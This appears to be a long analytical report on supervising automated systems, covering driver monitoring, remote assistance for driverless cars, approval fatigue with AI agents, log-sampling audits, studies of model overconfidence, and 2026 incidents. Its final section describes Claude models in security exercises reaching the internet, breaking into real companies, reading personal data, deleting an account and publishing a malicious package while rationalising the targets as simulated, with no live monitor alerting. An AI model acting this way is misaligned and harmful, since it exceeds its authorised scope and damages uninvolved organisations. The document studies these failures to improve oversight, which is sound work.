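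The usual reply is better driver monitoring. Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, requires cars with its top rating to detect a driver who looks away for more than three seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds in any thirty. Only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The driver in San Antonio exceeded the ten-second limit and didn't look at the road long enough in those last five seconds to reset the count, so a system built to this standard would probably have warned him. Since July 2026 the EU has required distraction warnings in all new vehicles. The United States has no equivalent rule, though the NTSB wants one.

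Another approach is to leave the driver something to do. The NTSB cites a 2024 study of systems that let drivers share the steering. These systems keep to the middle of the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel the imperfection, but only while their hands are on the wheel.

Neither approach helps a driver who is watching carefully but can't tell where the domain ends. Koopman asks how faded lane paint can be before a camera loses it, or how thick haze must be to count as fog. A driver can't measure either, so Koopman recommends that the car enforce such limits itself.

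### Taking over when the car asks

A Level 3 driver doesn't have to watch the road, which removes the vigilance problem but creates a delay when the driver has to take over. The ten seconds that UN Regulation 157 gives the driver may not be enough. According to Koopman, supervisors who have tuned out can easily need tens of seconds to regain awareness, while a normal drive can turn into a fatal crash within a few seconds.

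That is a general range, not an experimental result, and it concerns Level 2 supervisors. But a Level 3 driver, who may legitimately have been absorbed in something else for half an hour, is unlikely to be faster. At 130 km/h, a driver who needs 20 seconds to understand the situation travels about 720 metres in that time. The driver may grab the wheel long before then, so a quick response to the request doesn't prove that the driver is ready to handle the problem. Takeover requests therefore suit exits from the operating domain that the car can forecast, such as the end of the approved motorway.

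### Remote assistance for driverless vehicles

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to take over, so companies employ people elsewhere to help. Hans and Walter distinguish three versions of this job. In remote monitoring, a person observes the vehicle in real time but can't drive it. In remote assistance, a person answers queries from the vehicle or suggests a route, but the vehicle drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes from a distance.

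Hans and Walter prefer remote driving for roadworks and other fast-changing situations, because a vehicle that needs assistance usually has to stop and wait. Hans works for Vay, a company that develops remote driving. He and Walter acknowledge that remote driving depends much more heavily on a stable network connection.

In *Advice, not control* (2026), Waymo wrote that its remote assistance agents do not continuously monitor vehicles and respond only when a car requests information. In February 2026, the company had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The agents therefore do not help a car that misjudges a flood and does not request information.

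A system that asks a human for help can still get a wrong answer. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. This is the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

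The car had stopped correctly and detected that it needed to check, but the human supervisor's advice led it to commit a traffic violation. Waymo says its cars can reject such advice, but this one didn't.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, collected answers from seven driverless-vehicle companies in 2026 and discusses the Austin incident. Half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local driving licence, and Markey's office asked whether the agent in the Austin incident held a US licence. That agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing probably doesn't explain the error.

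Markey's office also worries about communication delays. The companies' average one-way delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and earlier research suggested that 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That matters for Tesla, whose staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 10 mph. The delay matters much less than the accuracy of the answer when a stationary car is waiting for an answer about a bus.

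All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether there are enough supervisors. If each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each question takes 30 seconds to answer, 25 agents are busy on average, so 70 would be plenty. If a storm makes every car ask four times an hour, the work needs 100 agents, and with only 70, some cars will have to wait. Bad weather pushes many cars towards their limits at once, so average workloads are a poor guide to staffing.

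Companies can plan for a supervisor who doesn't respond. Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that a driverless Aurora truck will pull safely off the road if no specialist responds. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, and the company says it gives them breaks away from their desks, limits personal devices and records every session for review. May Mobility's agents can approve driving choices that may take a vehicle outside its "pre-approved driving behavior", according to the company's reply, which Markey's office published with Interiano's. The vehicle proposes these choices, and a person decides whether to allow them.

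### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic. Even careful users would approve nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, although some may have just wanted a different plan.

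Researchers can measure scrutiny directly only by planting dangerous requests and counting how often people refuse them. In Anthropic's trial with paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They caught about 17% of the dangerous prompts early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's catch rate did not change with session length.

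The classifier caught more than six times as many commands as the testers did. The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may take more care when their own work is at stake, but a bit of extra care would not close that gap. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier its default.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who don't work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and passed the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow",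 "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| Model passes on doubtful actions | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Participant's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model in the second group detected all seven overreach actions and referred them to participants, who approved 46% of them. In the third group, participants chose "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan continued recruiting for this group after random assignment had ended, so its result is somewhat less reliable. Participants reported a strong sense of control under all three arrangements, even the one that blocked the least.

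Showing fewer prompts is a popular remedy for approval fatigue, but these results count against relying on it alone. Both groups with fewer prompts blocked less overreach than the group that had to decide on everything, though the difference between the first two groups was small.

Some approvals of overreach may not have been mistakes. In the group that saw every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. If people's intentions define the domain, an informed "yes" can bring an action inside it. Yan therefore treats what the task required and what the user prefers as separate standards. It is harder to believe that the 35% who let the assistant read private messages had all thought about it and wanted this, but no real messages were at risk.

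Yan's participants blocked 60% of the overreach when they saw every action, far more than the 13.6% that Anthropic's testers caught. The tasks were different, but it probably helped that Yan described each action in plain language and that more than a third of the actions were overreach. Anthropic's testers had to find one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to most real work.

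The wording of an approval prompt matters because a command often doesn't reveal its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had approved all actions in advance. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script without showing what the script did. Some reports involved both problems.

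A prompt can be more useful if it includes what the agent has already done. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that links each request to earlier actions and organises the evidence around their combined effect. For the split invoice, the clerk would see a second payment of $4,500 to the same supplier, bringing the total to $9,000.

Refusals can be ambiguous too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes a software practitioner who refused several requests, after which the agent continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still within the intended boundary. An agent can learn from a refusal that a command is forbidden, but not whether the user objects to the method or the goal. The paper also warns against treating repeated approvals as trust, since they may reflect habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. A tool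 that learned a user's limits from past clicks could therefore learn the wrong ones.

### Reading a sample of the records

An auditor can spend an hour reading the records of one agent run and compare its first step with its fortieth. Anthropic found configuration errors in its own test environments this way. But an agent can produce records much faster than anyone can read them.

Suppose an auditor reads 2% of runs, chosen at random, and spots 80% of the exits in them. The chance of catching any particular exit is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. If there are six exits, each in a different run, the chance of catching at least one is

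1 − (1 − 0.016)⁶ ≈ 0.09,

or about 9%. Ten times out of eleven, the auditor would find nothing and might conclude that the agent never left its domain.

A more careful reader would barely improve the odds. Someone who spotted every exit in the runs they read would have only an 11% chance of finding any of the six, because almost all the exits are in runs that nobody opened. With the original reader, the company would have to review about 40% of all runs to reach a 90% chance. If all six exits happened in the same run, reading 2% of runs would give at most a 2% chance of finding any of them.

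Choosing the runs better makes a much bigger difference. If a classifier selects the 2%, and each exit has a 50% chance of being selected, the chance of catching a particular exit rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The chance of catching at least one of six rises to 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%, with the same amount of reading. The auditor should still read some runs at random to find the kinds of exit that the classifier overlooks.

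Review also requires a record. After the BlueCruise crashes, investigators needed Ford's help, and a special tool from one of its suppliers, to establish that the cars had been in hands-free mode. US rules don't require carmakers to record this. The NTSB has recommended that they do, and points out that since 2022 the EU has required new car models to record the state of their safety systems before a crash.

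Even a complete record of an agent leaving its intended operating domain cannot prevent that exit, and in 2026 some exits were discovered only long after the runs had ended. A late discovery can still prevent the next exit if somebody responds by changing a limit or retraining a guard.

### When to rely on a supervisor

A supervisor can prevent harm only if they can notice the exit, understand it and act before the harm occurs. Designers can speed up that response and delay the harm. If the invoice company holds every payment overnight, the clerk has hours rather than seconds to object. Aurora's trucks also gain time by pulling over when nobody answers.

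Supervisors must also be able to recognise the part of the boundary they are responsible for. Koopman recommends that Level 2 features have clear-cut limits that a non-technical driver can easily understand. If a car never responds to traffic lights, the driver knows to handle them. A car that stops at most traffic lights may be more dangerous, because the driver can't predict which ones it will miss.

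How often people have to review actions also matters. The testers in Anthropic's trial did worst after dozens of prompts. A programmer who reviews two important changes a day may do considerably better, though the trial didn't test this. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's recommendation that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. A company could test its own staff by planting harmless test cases among their prompts, as Anthropic did, and measuring how many they catch.

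Companies don't always have an incentive to detect that a system has left its intended operating domain. Koopman describes a loophole in US state laws that regulate automated vehicles from Level 3 up. A manufacturer can avoid these laws by naming a human supervisor and calling its system Level 2, even if that supervisor sits in an office and watches ten cars at once. The manufacturer can then blame the supervisor for a crash that no one in that position could have prevented.

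Some exits from the operating domain are hard to catch even with plenty of time. The clerk can find the mistake in the backdated discount only by recalculating it from the contract and two earlier orders, which takes about as long as doing the job without the agent. A clerk with time to recalculate ten drafts a day has to choose which ten, and the agent's stated confidence helps only if it is lower for the drafts that are wrong.

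## Do models know the limits of their competence?

The invoice agent's stated confidence can help the clerk choose which drafts to check even if every figure is too high, as long as wrong drafts get lower figures than right ones. Overstated confidence is a failure of calibration, and failing to give wrong drafts lower confidence than right ones is a failure of discrimination. A model can have either fault without the other.

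### Overconfident but well ranked

Suppose the invoice agent states its confidence on 300 familiar invoices, and the clerk checks them all.

| Stated confidence | Invoices | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100 | 92 |
| 90% | 100 | 60 |
| 80% | 100 | 10 |

The agent is overconfident at every confidence level. On average it predicts an 89% chance of success, but it succeeds only 54% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure of calibration, is the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, weighted by the number of cases at each level. The gaps here are 6, 30 and 70 percentage points, which gives an ECE of 0.35, compared with zero for a perfectly calibrated agent.

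To measure discrimination, pick one correct draft and one wrong draft at random. AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher stated confidence, with a tie counting as half. The 162 correct and 138 wrong drafts form 22,356 pairs. The correct draft has the higher confidence in 17,360 of them and ties in 4,036, which gives

(17,360 + 4,036/2) / 22,356 ≈ 0.87.

This is a good score, and it would stay the same if the agent lowered every figure by 20 points.

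If a wrong payment still loses nine times what a right one gains, the company can let the agent pay only when it states 98% confidence. The agent is then right 92% of the time, so despite its overconfidence, its average gain per invoice is 0.92 − 0.08 × 9 = 0.2 times the gain from a right payment.

Then a new supplier starts sending invoices with backdated discounts. The agent still states 98% confidence but gets only half of these invoices right, so the average result drops to 0.5 − 0.5 × 9 = −4 per invoice. A confidence threshold set on known tasks stops working when the tasks change, unless the model's confidence falls along with its success rate.

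### Models betting on their own code

In the first of three experiments in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) showed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta 1,140 short Python tasks and asked each model for the probability that it would solve each one. The prompt warned that failing after predicting success would be a serious mistake. They then had each model attempt the tasks separately from the predictions. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

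In the second experiment, each model received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers chose tasks so that half the contracts were solvable, so accepting everything or declining everything would earn nothing on average. A model that always predicted correctly whether it would succeed would average $0.50 per contract offered. After each accepted contract, the researchers told the model whether it had succeeded. They also instructed it to treat failures as a sign of overconfidence. The experiment covered all 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks.

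Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to decline contracts, accepting about half by the fifth one, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and it earned roughly nothing. Sonnet's ability to rank the tasks hadn't improved, so its gains came from becoming more cautious. All the models remained overconfident, even after failing about half the time.

The models' decisions were roughly rational given the probabilities they stated. Each model accepted contracts above a fairly consistent confidence threshold and declined those below it. The results were poor mainly because the stated probabilities were too high. Since the models act on their stated confidence, using a stopping threshold makes sense in principle, but the confidence needs correcting first.

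The contracts were also an easy test of self-knowledge in one respect. Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, so a model could do well with only a general sense of which programs are hard. Tasks that only one of the models fails would be a stricter test.

The third experiment used 499 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which come from real software projects. Each of ten models could make up to 70 tool calls per problem, such as running a command. After every call, the model had to estimate its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each problem. Four of the ten models had significantly better discrimination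 at the end than after the first call.

The Sonnet models at first got better at distinguishing problems they would solve from problems they would fail, then became worse at it than when they started. Their confidence rose quickly on the problems they went on to solve, but later it also crept up on the ones they were failing, which narrowed the gap. This makes it harder to detect that an agent has left its operating domain partway through a task, because the warning signal weakens as the agent goes further wrong.

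In the first two experiments, the researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise solve the task before predicting the result. The third experiment allowed hidden reasoning, but the four reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old.

### Asking a reviewer to look for bugs

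If an agent is too optimistic while it works, a separate review afterwards might be more realistic. In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on 100 harder software problems from SWE-bench Pro in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. One agent wrote a fix, and a second agent running on the same model read the changed code, without running it, and estimated the probability that the fix was correct. In another version, they told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating.

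| Model | Actual success | Predicted, ordinary review | Predicted, bug hunt | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 61% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 62% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 47% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Gemini's ordinary reviews ranked the fixes barely better than chance. Before work began, Gemini had predicted 99% success on average, so its predictions could hardly distinguish riskier tasks from safer ones.

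One failed fix was meant to make a new identifier appear in a library catalogue's search results. The ordinary reviewer found the one-line change plausible and gave it an 85% chance of working. The reviewer looking for bugs followed the data further, noticed that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and gave the fix 25%.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence in all three models, but it did not always help them recognise which fixes were wrong. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about as much for good fixes (11 points) as for bad ones (12 points). Rescaling its ordinary estimates against past results would have calibrated them better, giving an expected calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 after looking for bugs. Gemini and Claude lowered their estimates more for bad fixes than for good ones, so they may have become better at telling the two apart, but with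 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance. Looking for bugs also cost about twice as much per fix for GPT-5.2-Codex.

Rescaling has the same weakness as the invoice company's threshold, because both need past results from similar tasks. A bug hunt doesn't need them, so it may be more useful outside the domain, but this study didn't test that.

The researchers also had a second agent watch the work in progress. Its confidence fell over time in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but it fell by nearly as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A company that called in a person whenever confidence dropped would have interrupted almost every Claude run. Barkan and colleagues had found confidence rising in Claude Sonnet models, so even the direction of change seems to depend on the model and on how researchers ask.

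Agreement between models did not help much either. Before the work began, all three models made the same pass-or-fail prediction on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. This fits the earlier evidence that different language models make many of the same errors.

### When the tasks get harder

AI systems usually succeed less often outside their intended domain. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) measured whether their confidence falls too. It compared three models on two sets of tasks that an agent completes by typing terminal commands, OpenThoughts-TBLite, with 100 tasks, and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1, with 89. Each model estimated its probability of success after reading only the task description. GLM-5.2 is a large open-weight model, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer device.

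| Model | Actual, easier set | Predicted, easier set | Actual, harder set | Predicted, harder set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | about 86% | 62% | about 77% |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | about 77% | 32% | about 56% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | about 80% | 22% | about 63% |

All three models predicted less success on the harder tasks, but their predictions fell less than their actual success did. The gap between the two grew from 13 to 15 points for GLM-5.2, from 22 to 24 for Tmax-9B and from 38 to 41 for Qwen3.5-9B.

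For detecting domain exit, the direction of this error matters more than its size. Suppose a company finds that Tmax-9B's predictions are 22 points too high on the easier tasks and subtracts 22 points from every later prediction. On the harder tasks, the corrected predictions are still about 2 points too high, which the company would hardly notice and which could be chance with so few tasks. But both sets contain the same kind of work, and the models could apparently recognise much of the extra difficulty from the task descriptions. If the gap keeps growing as tasks become less familiar, the correction will fall increasingly short.

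Averages also hide large errors on single tasks. On a task that involved authentication over a web connection, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% success rate. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts, and Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32. Qwen3.5-9B's prediction was closer on another task, where it predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts. But when it reviewed those attempts afterwards, it marked 31 of them as successful.

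### Hard tasks and failing attempts

A failure predictor can get a high AUROC by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't recognise when an attempt is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An agent tries two software tasks ten times each, solving the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that ignores what the agent does and scores each attempt by its task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 attempts. Within either task it gets 0.50, because it gives all ten attempts the same score.

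The same thing happened in their large data sets. In one with about 80,000 runs, a predictor that used only how often each model had failed each task scored 0.945 overall but exactly 0.50 within tasks. Predictors that read the agent's first few steps scored about 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks. In tests on one data set, stopping bad runs early saved enough computing to be worthwhile only when the within-task score reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. For some agents, prediction improved later in the run.

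How much this matters depends on how the system leaves its domain. If the invoice agent receives a type of invoice it usually gets wrong, it only needs to recognise that the task is hard, and it can then decline to start. If it usually handles such invoices but misreads a clause at step 12, only a signal about that particular run would help. Barkan et al. and Kaddour et al. both compared successes and failures across different tasks, so even their modest scores may overstate how well a model detects that its current attempt is failing.

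### Signals inside the model

A model's activations may contain a better estimate of whether its answer is wrong than the confidence it states. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a small model that used 30 instead of 7 for the days in a week in a maths problem, then rated its confidence at five out of five. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, gave that solution an error score of 0.93. Across 100 problems, the probe's AUROC was about 0.95.

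That is far better than the stated confidence in the agent studies, though the tasks were much simpler. But the probe was trained on maths problems, and when the researchers applied it to common-sense questions, its AUROC fell to about 0.55. Probes trained on the common-sense questions reached 0.63 to 0.69, so there was some signal that the maths probe mostly failed to detect.

*No Answer Needed* (2025) reports a better result from a probe that predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using its activations after the question but before it had written an answer. A probe trained on trivia worked on several other sets of questions, and lost less accuracy there than an outside classifier that read only the question's text. Neither method predicted success well on school-level arithmetic. An engineer relying on such a probe would therefore need to know which new tasks it still works on,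 and these results don't provide a general rule.

Longer reasoning may make the signal harder to read in advance. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort. When they raised the effort from low to high, its maths accuracy rose from 87% to 92%, but a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the model probably still encoded much of the information in a less accessible form.

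On competition maths problems, the probes' predictions correlated at 0.83 to 0.87 with how hard students found each problem, but only at 0.40 to 0.64 with how often the model itself succeeded. The second correlation is the one that matters for detecting a competence exit, because a probe that mostly tracks human difficulty could give a reassuring score when the model fails at something people find easy.

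### Declining when there is no good answer

Some studies skip the probability and count how often a model declines to answer. AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 data sets, mixes answerable questions with ones that have no proper answer, for example because a necessary fact is missing. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026), which used it to test a model trained to answer "I don't know", notes that the benchmark classifies questions only as answerable or unanswerable. The benchmark therefore can't credit a model for declining a question that is answerable but too hard for it, which would be the right response to a competence exit.

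Abstention tests cover one part of the problem, which is whether a model notices that a request doesn't fit. Training models to reason seems to make them worse at this, a result from AbstentionBench that *PhantomBench* (2026) cites. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared reasoning models with versions of the same models trained only to follow instructions, and traced the weaker abstention to the reasoning training. The reasoning models also wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, without concluding that they should stop. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved abstention.

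The problem also affects models that direct robots. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six leading vision-language models on 6,069 pairs of images and instructions. When the object in the instruction wasn't in the picture, the models declined 41.3% of the time on average. When the instruction was ambiguous, for example "pick up the cup" with two cups on the table, they declined only 2.6% of the time. GPT-5.4 declined less often when set to reason for longer.

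The newest models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. The autumn 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* include a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't get right. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, so it declined or gave a partial answer on almost all the questions it didn't get right.

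The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of the questions correctly. Its net score, essentially correct answers minus wrong ones, was 46, so it must have answered about 22% wrongly, or roughly two thirds of the questions it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54, and its hallucination rate, which measures that same share, was 11%. These figures imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly.

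If a wrong answer loses nine times what a right one gains, Carbon gains about 0.1 per question (0.59 − 0.05 × 9) and Fable loses about 1.3 (0.68 − 0.22 × 9). So a company could do better with the less accurate model. Fable might decline more often if its instructions stated the stakes. These questions are factual, and a model that declines them at the right times could still misjudge whether it can complete a 40-step task.

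### Are Claude models improving?

The best evidence of steady progress comes from the first experiment by Barkan and colleagues. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in general ability, and the models appeared to get better at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend. If the Claude trend continued, later Claude models would be much better at recognising tasks they can't do.

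But most Claude models in that experiment still discriminated less well than several GPT and Llama models, so part of the trend was catching up. The trend didn't hold in the other experiments. Claude Opus 4 handled the contracts worse than every Sonnet model, and the Sonnet models grew more overconfident during long tasks. Kaddour and colleagues later found that Claude Opus 4.5 was less overconfident than the other two models after an ordinary review, but still predicted more than twice its actual success rate.

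Anthropic's reports on newer models are also mixed. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it had found "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 declined factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. Neither finding comes from a repeat of the original experiment, so the trend on short coding tasks may well have continued, but it would be risky to assume that it extends to long or unfamiliar tasks.

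### Training models to judge themselves

Developers don't have to wait for self-assessment to improve with general ability, because they can train it directly. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent that carries out household tasks in a text simulation. At every step, the agent stated a confidence c that it would eventually succeed. Once the attempt had ended, each step earned a reward of

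1 − (c − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time in some situation, stating 0.70 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.95 earns only 0.73, so honesty pays better than bravado.

The ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent didn't become worse at its tasks. As in the larger data sets, it learned mainly which tasks it would fail, and was much less able to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. Hathidara also warns about a shortcut. In a separate experiment on recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output did at least as well as the trained confidence in two of three environments.

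That leaves open whether such training works on tasks unlike those in the training data. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*. They used only maths or only science questions to train small models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a question themselves or pass it to a stronger model. They then tested these decisions on 722 Python problems.

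Before the training, a model with 1.7 billion parameters chose to attempt essentially all the Python problems but solved only 56% of them on a single try. After training on maths, it attempted 83% and solved 58%. Its choices also became more accurate, and the score for the two options rose from 0.36 to 0.64 out of 1. A model with 4 billion parameters improved by a similar amount after training on science.

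The skill partly carries over, which is the most encouraging result here for self-detection. But the share of problems the smaller model attempted still exceeded the share it could solve in one try by about 25 percentage points, down from 44.

Yang and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely learned which problems are hard for any model. They compared the trained models with a rule that skipped the same number of problems, choosing those a different model failed most often. The trained models' own choices scored 0.05 to 0.06 higher, so they had learned something specific to their own abilities, but the advantage was small.

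### A test outside the domain

The self-assessment training hadn't included Python, but the models could already write it, so these problems weren't clearly outside their competence. None of the agent studies above deliberately moved tasks outside a stated domain and then measured whether confidence fell as fast as the success rate. That test would come closest to settling whether models know the limits of their competence.

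For the invoice agent, engineers would first set a confidence threshold on ordinary invoices and keep it fixed. They would then prepare batches of invoices that each fall outside the domain in a known way. One batch might contain simple invoices in Korean, which look strange but may be easy to process. Another might contain invoices with backdated discounts, which are hard to process despite looking ordinary. A third might combine the two. The agent would process every invoice several times so that the engineers could tell whether a failure came from a hard invoice or an unlucky attempt.

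For each batch, they would record the actual success rate, the average confidence, the AUROC and the share of wrong drafts that still passed the threshold. If success fell from 92% to 50% and confidence fell by about 40 points, the agent would have detected the change well. If confidence fell by only 10 points, most of the new errors would probably pass the threshold. The easy Korean invoices test for the opposite mistake, because an agent that loses confidence on them is only detecting that they look unusual.

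The engineers should also give the same invoices to a separate classifier. If it predicts the agent's failures as well as the agent does, they have little reason to rely on the agent's own estimate, since the agent is the system in doubt. The test would cover only competence, because an agent can judge its skill correctly and still be wrong about whether its target is real.

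## Who noticed when AI agents left their test environments in 2026

Between January and July 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents, all during security exercises that should have had no internet access. The models were skilled enough for the work, but they were wrong or careless about whose computers they were attacking.

Each exercise was a "capture the flag" challenge, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and must break into a target machine to find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests, supplied all four. The prompts didn't list which systems were in scope, and they stated that the models had no internet access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. The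 models ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks because the tests were meant to measure their full ability.

The models left the approved test conditions when they reached the internet, and attacking a company that had not agreed to it was an authority exit. In a fuller assessment in September, Anthropic counted seven runs across the four incidents, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time for someone to notice.

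### Four exercises that reached real organisations

The earliest incident, in January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that the task was impossible and tried to abort. The abort command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured its evaluation software. The model tried to give up seven more times. In between, it looked for other ways to finish, found the open connection and got into an outside party's machine, where it took administrator control, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model had used up its token budget. In its written reasoning, the model mostly described the machine as part of the exercise, though in three places it considered that the machines it was looking at might be unrelated.

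Anthropic dates the earliest of the other three incidents to April. The oldest model involved, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same real company in four runs. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the model took about 1,800 actions against its intended target without success. It then searched for anything else belonging to the fictional company and found a real company with a nearly identical name. It downloaded users' data, deleted an account, and stopped when the real company's server no longer responded.

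In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real, but this did not make it stop in any of them. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. The company's database also held evidence of earlier break-ins. Its user list contained suspicious accounts, including one with "ctf" (capture the flag) in its address, and Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left these accounts behind.

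Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 actions. Around action 1,400, it published a malicious software package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Early in the run, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.

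PyPI's security systems automatically removed the package in less than an hour, but the run continued, and the model was preparing another malicious package when its session timed out. PyPI had detected the malware but had no way of knowing that it came from a test that had gone wrong, or whom to contact.

The remaining incident involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. The model wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning on whether this internet was real. The evidence included genuine security certificates but also some implausibly fast replies. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet and that neighbouring machines were targets for other contestants. It broke into one company's systems. Roughly 470 actions after its first break-in, it recognised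 a real company's name, declared that company out of scope and stopped the attack. Replays from that point suggest that it would usually have continued for at least a few more steps.

The model was only one of seven possible detectors.

| Possible detector | Opus 4.6 (early version) | Opus 4.7 | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Tried to quit, then treated an outside machine as part of the exercise | Recognised a real company and continued | Considered that the internet might be real, then dismissed the idea | Took the internet for a replica, later recognised a real company and stopped |
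| The environment's limits | Internet open by mistake | Internet open by mistake | Internet open by mistake | Internet open by mistake |
| Live monitoring | No alert | No alert | No alert | No alert |
| Anthropic's staff | Found it in August | Found it on 24 July | Found it on 24 July | Found it on 24 July |
| Irregular | Did not notice | Did not notice | Did not notice | Did not notice |
| Affected organisation | No warning to Anthropic | No warning to Anthropic | No warning to Anthropic | No warning to Anthropic |
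| Outside services | None known to have noticed | None known to have noticed | PyPI removed the package | None known to have noticed |

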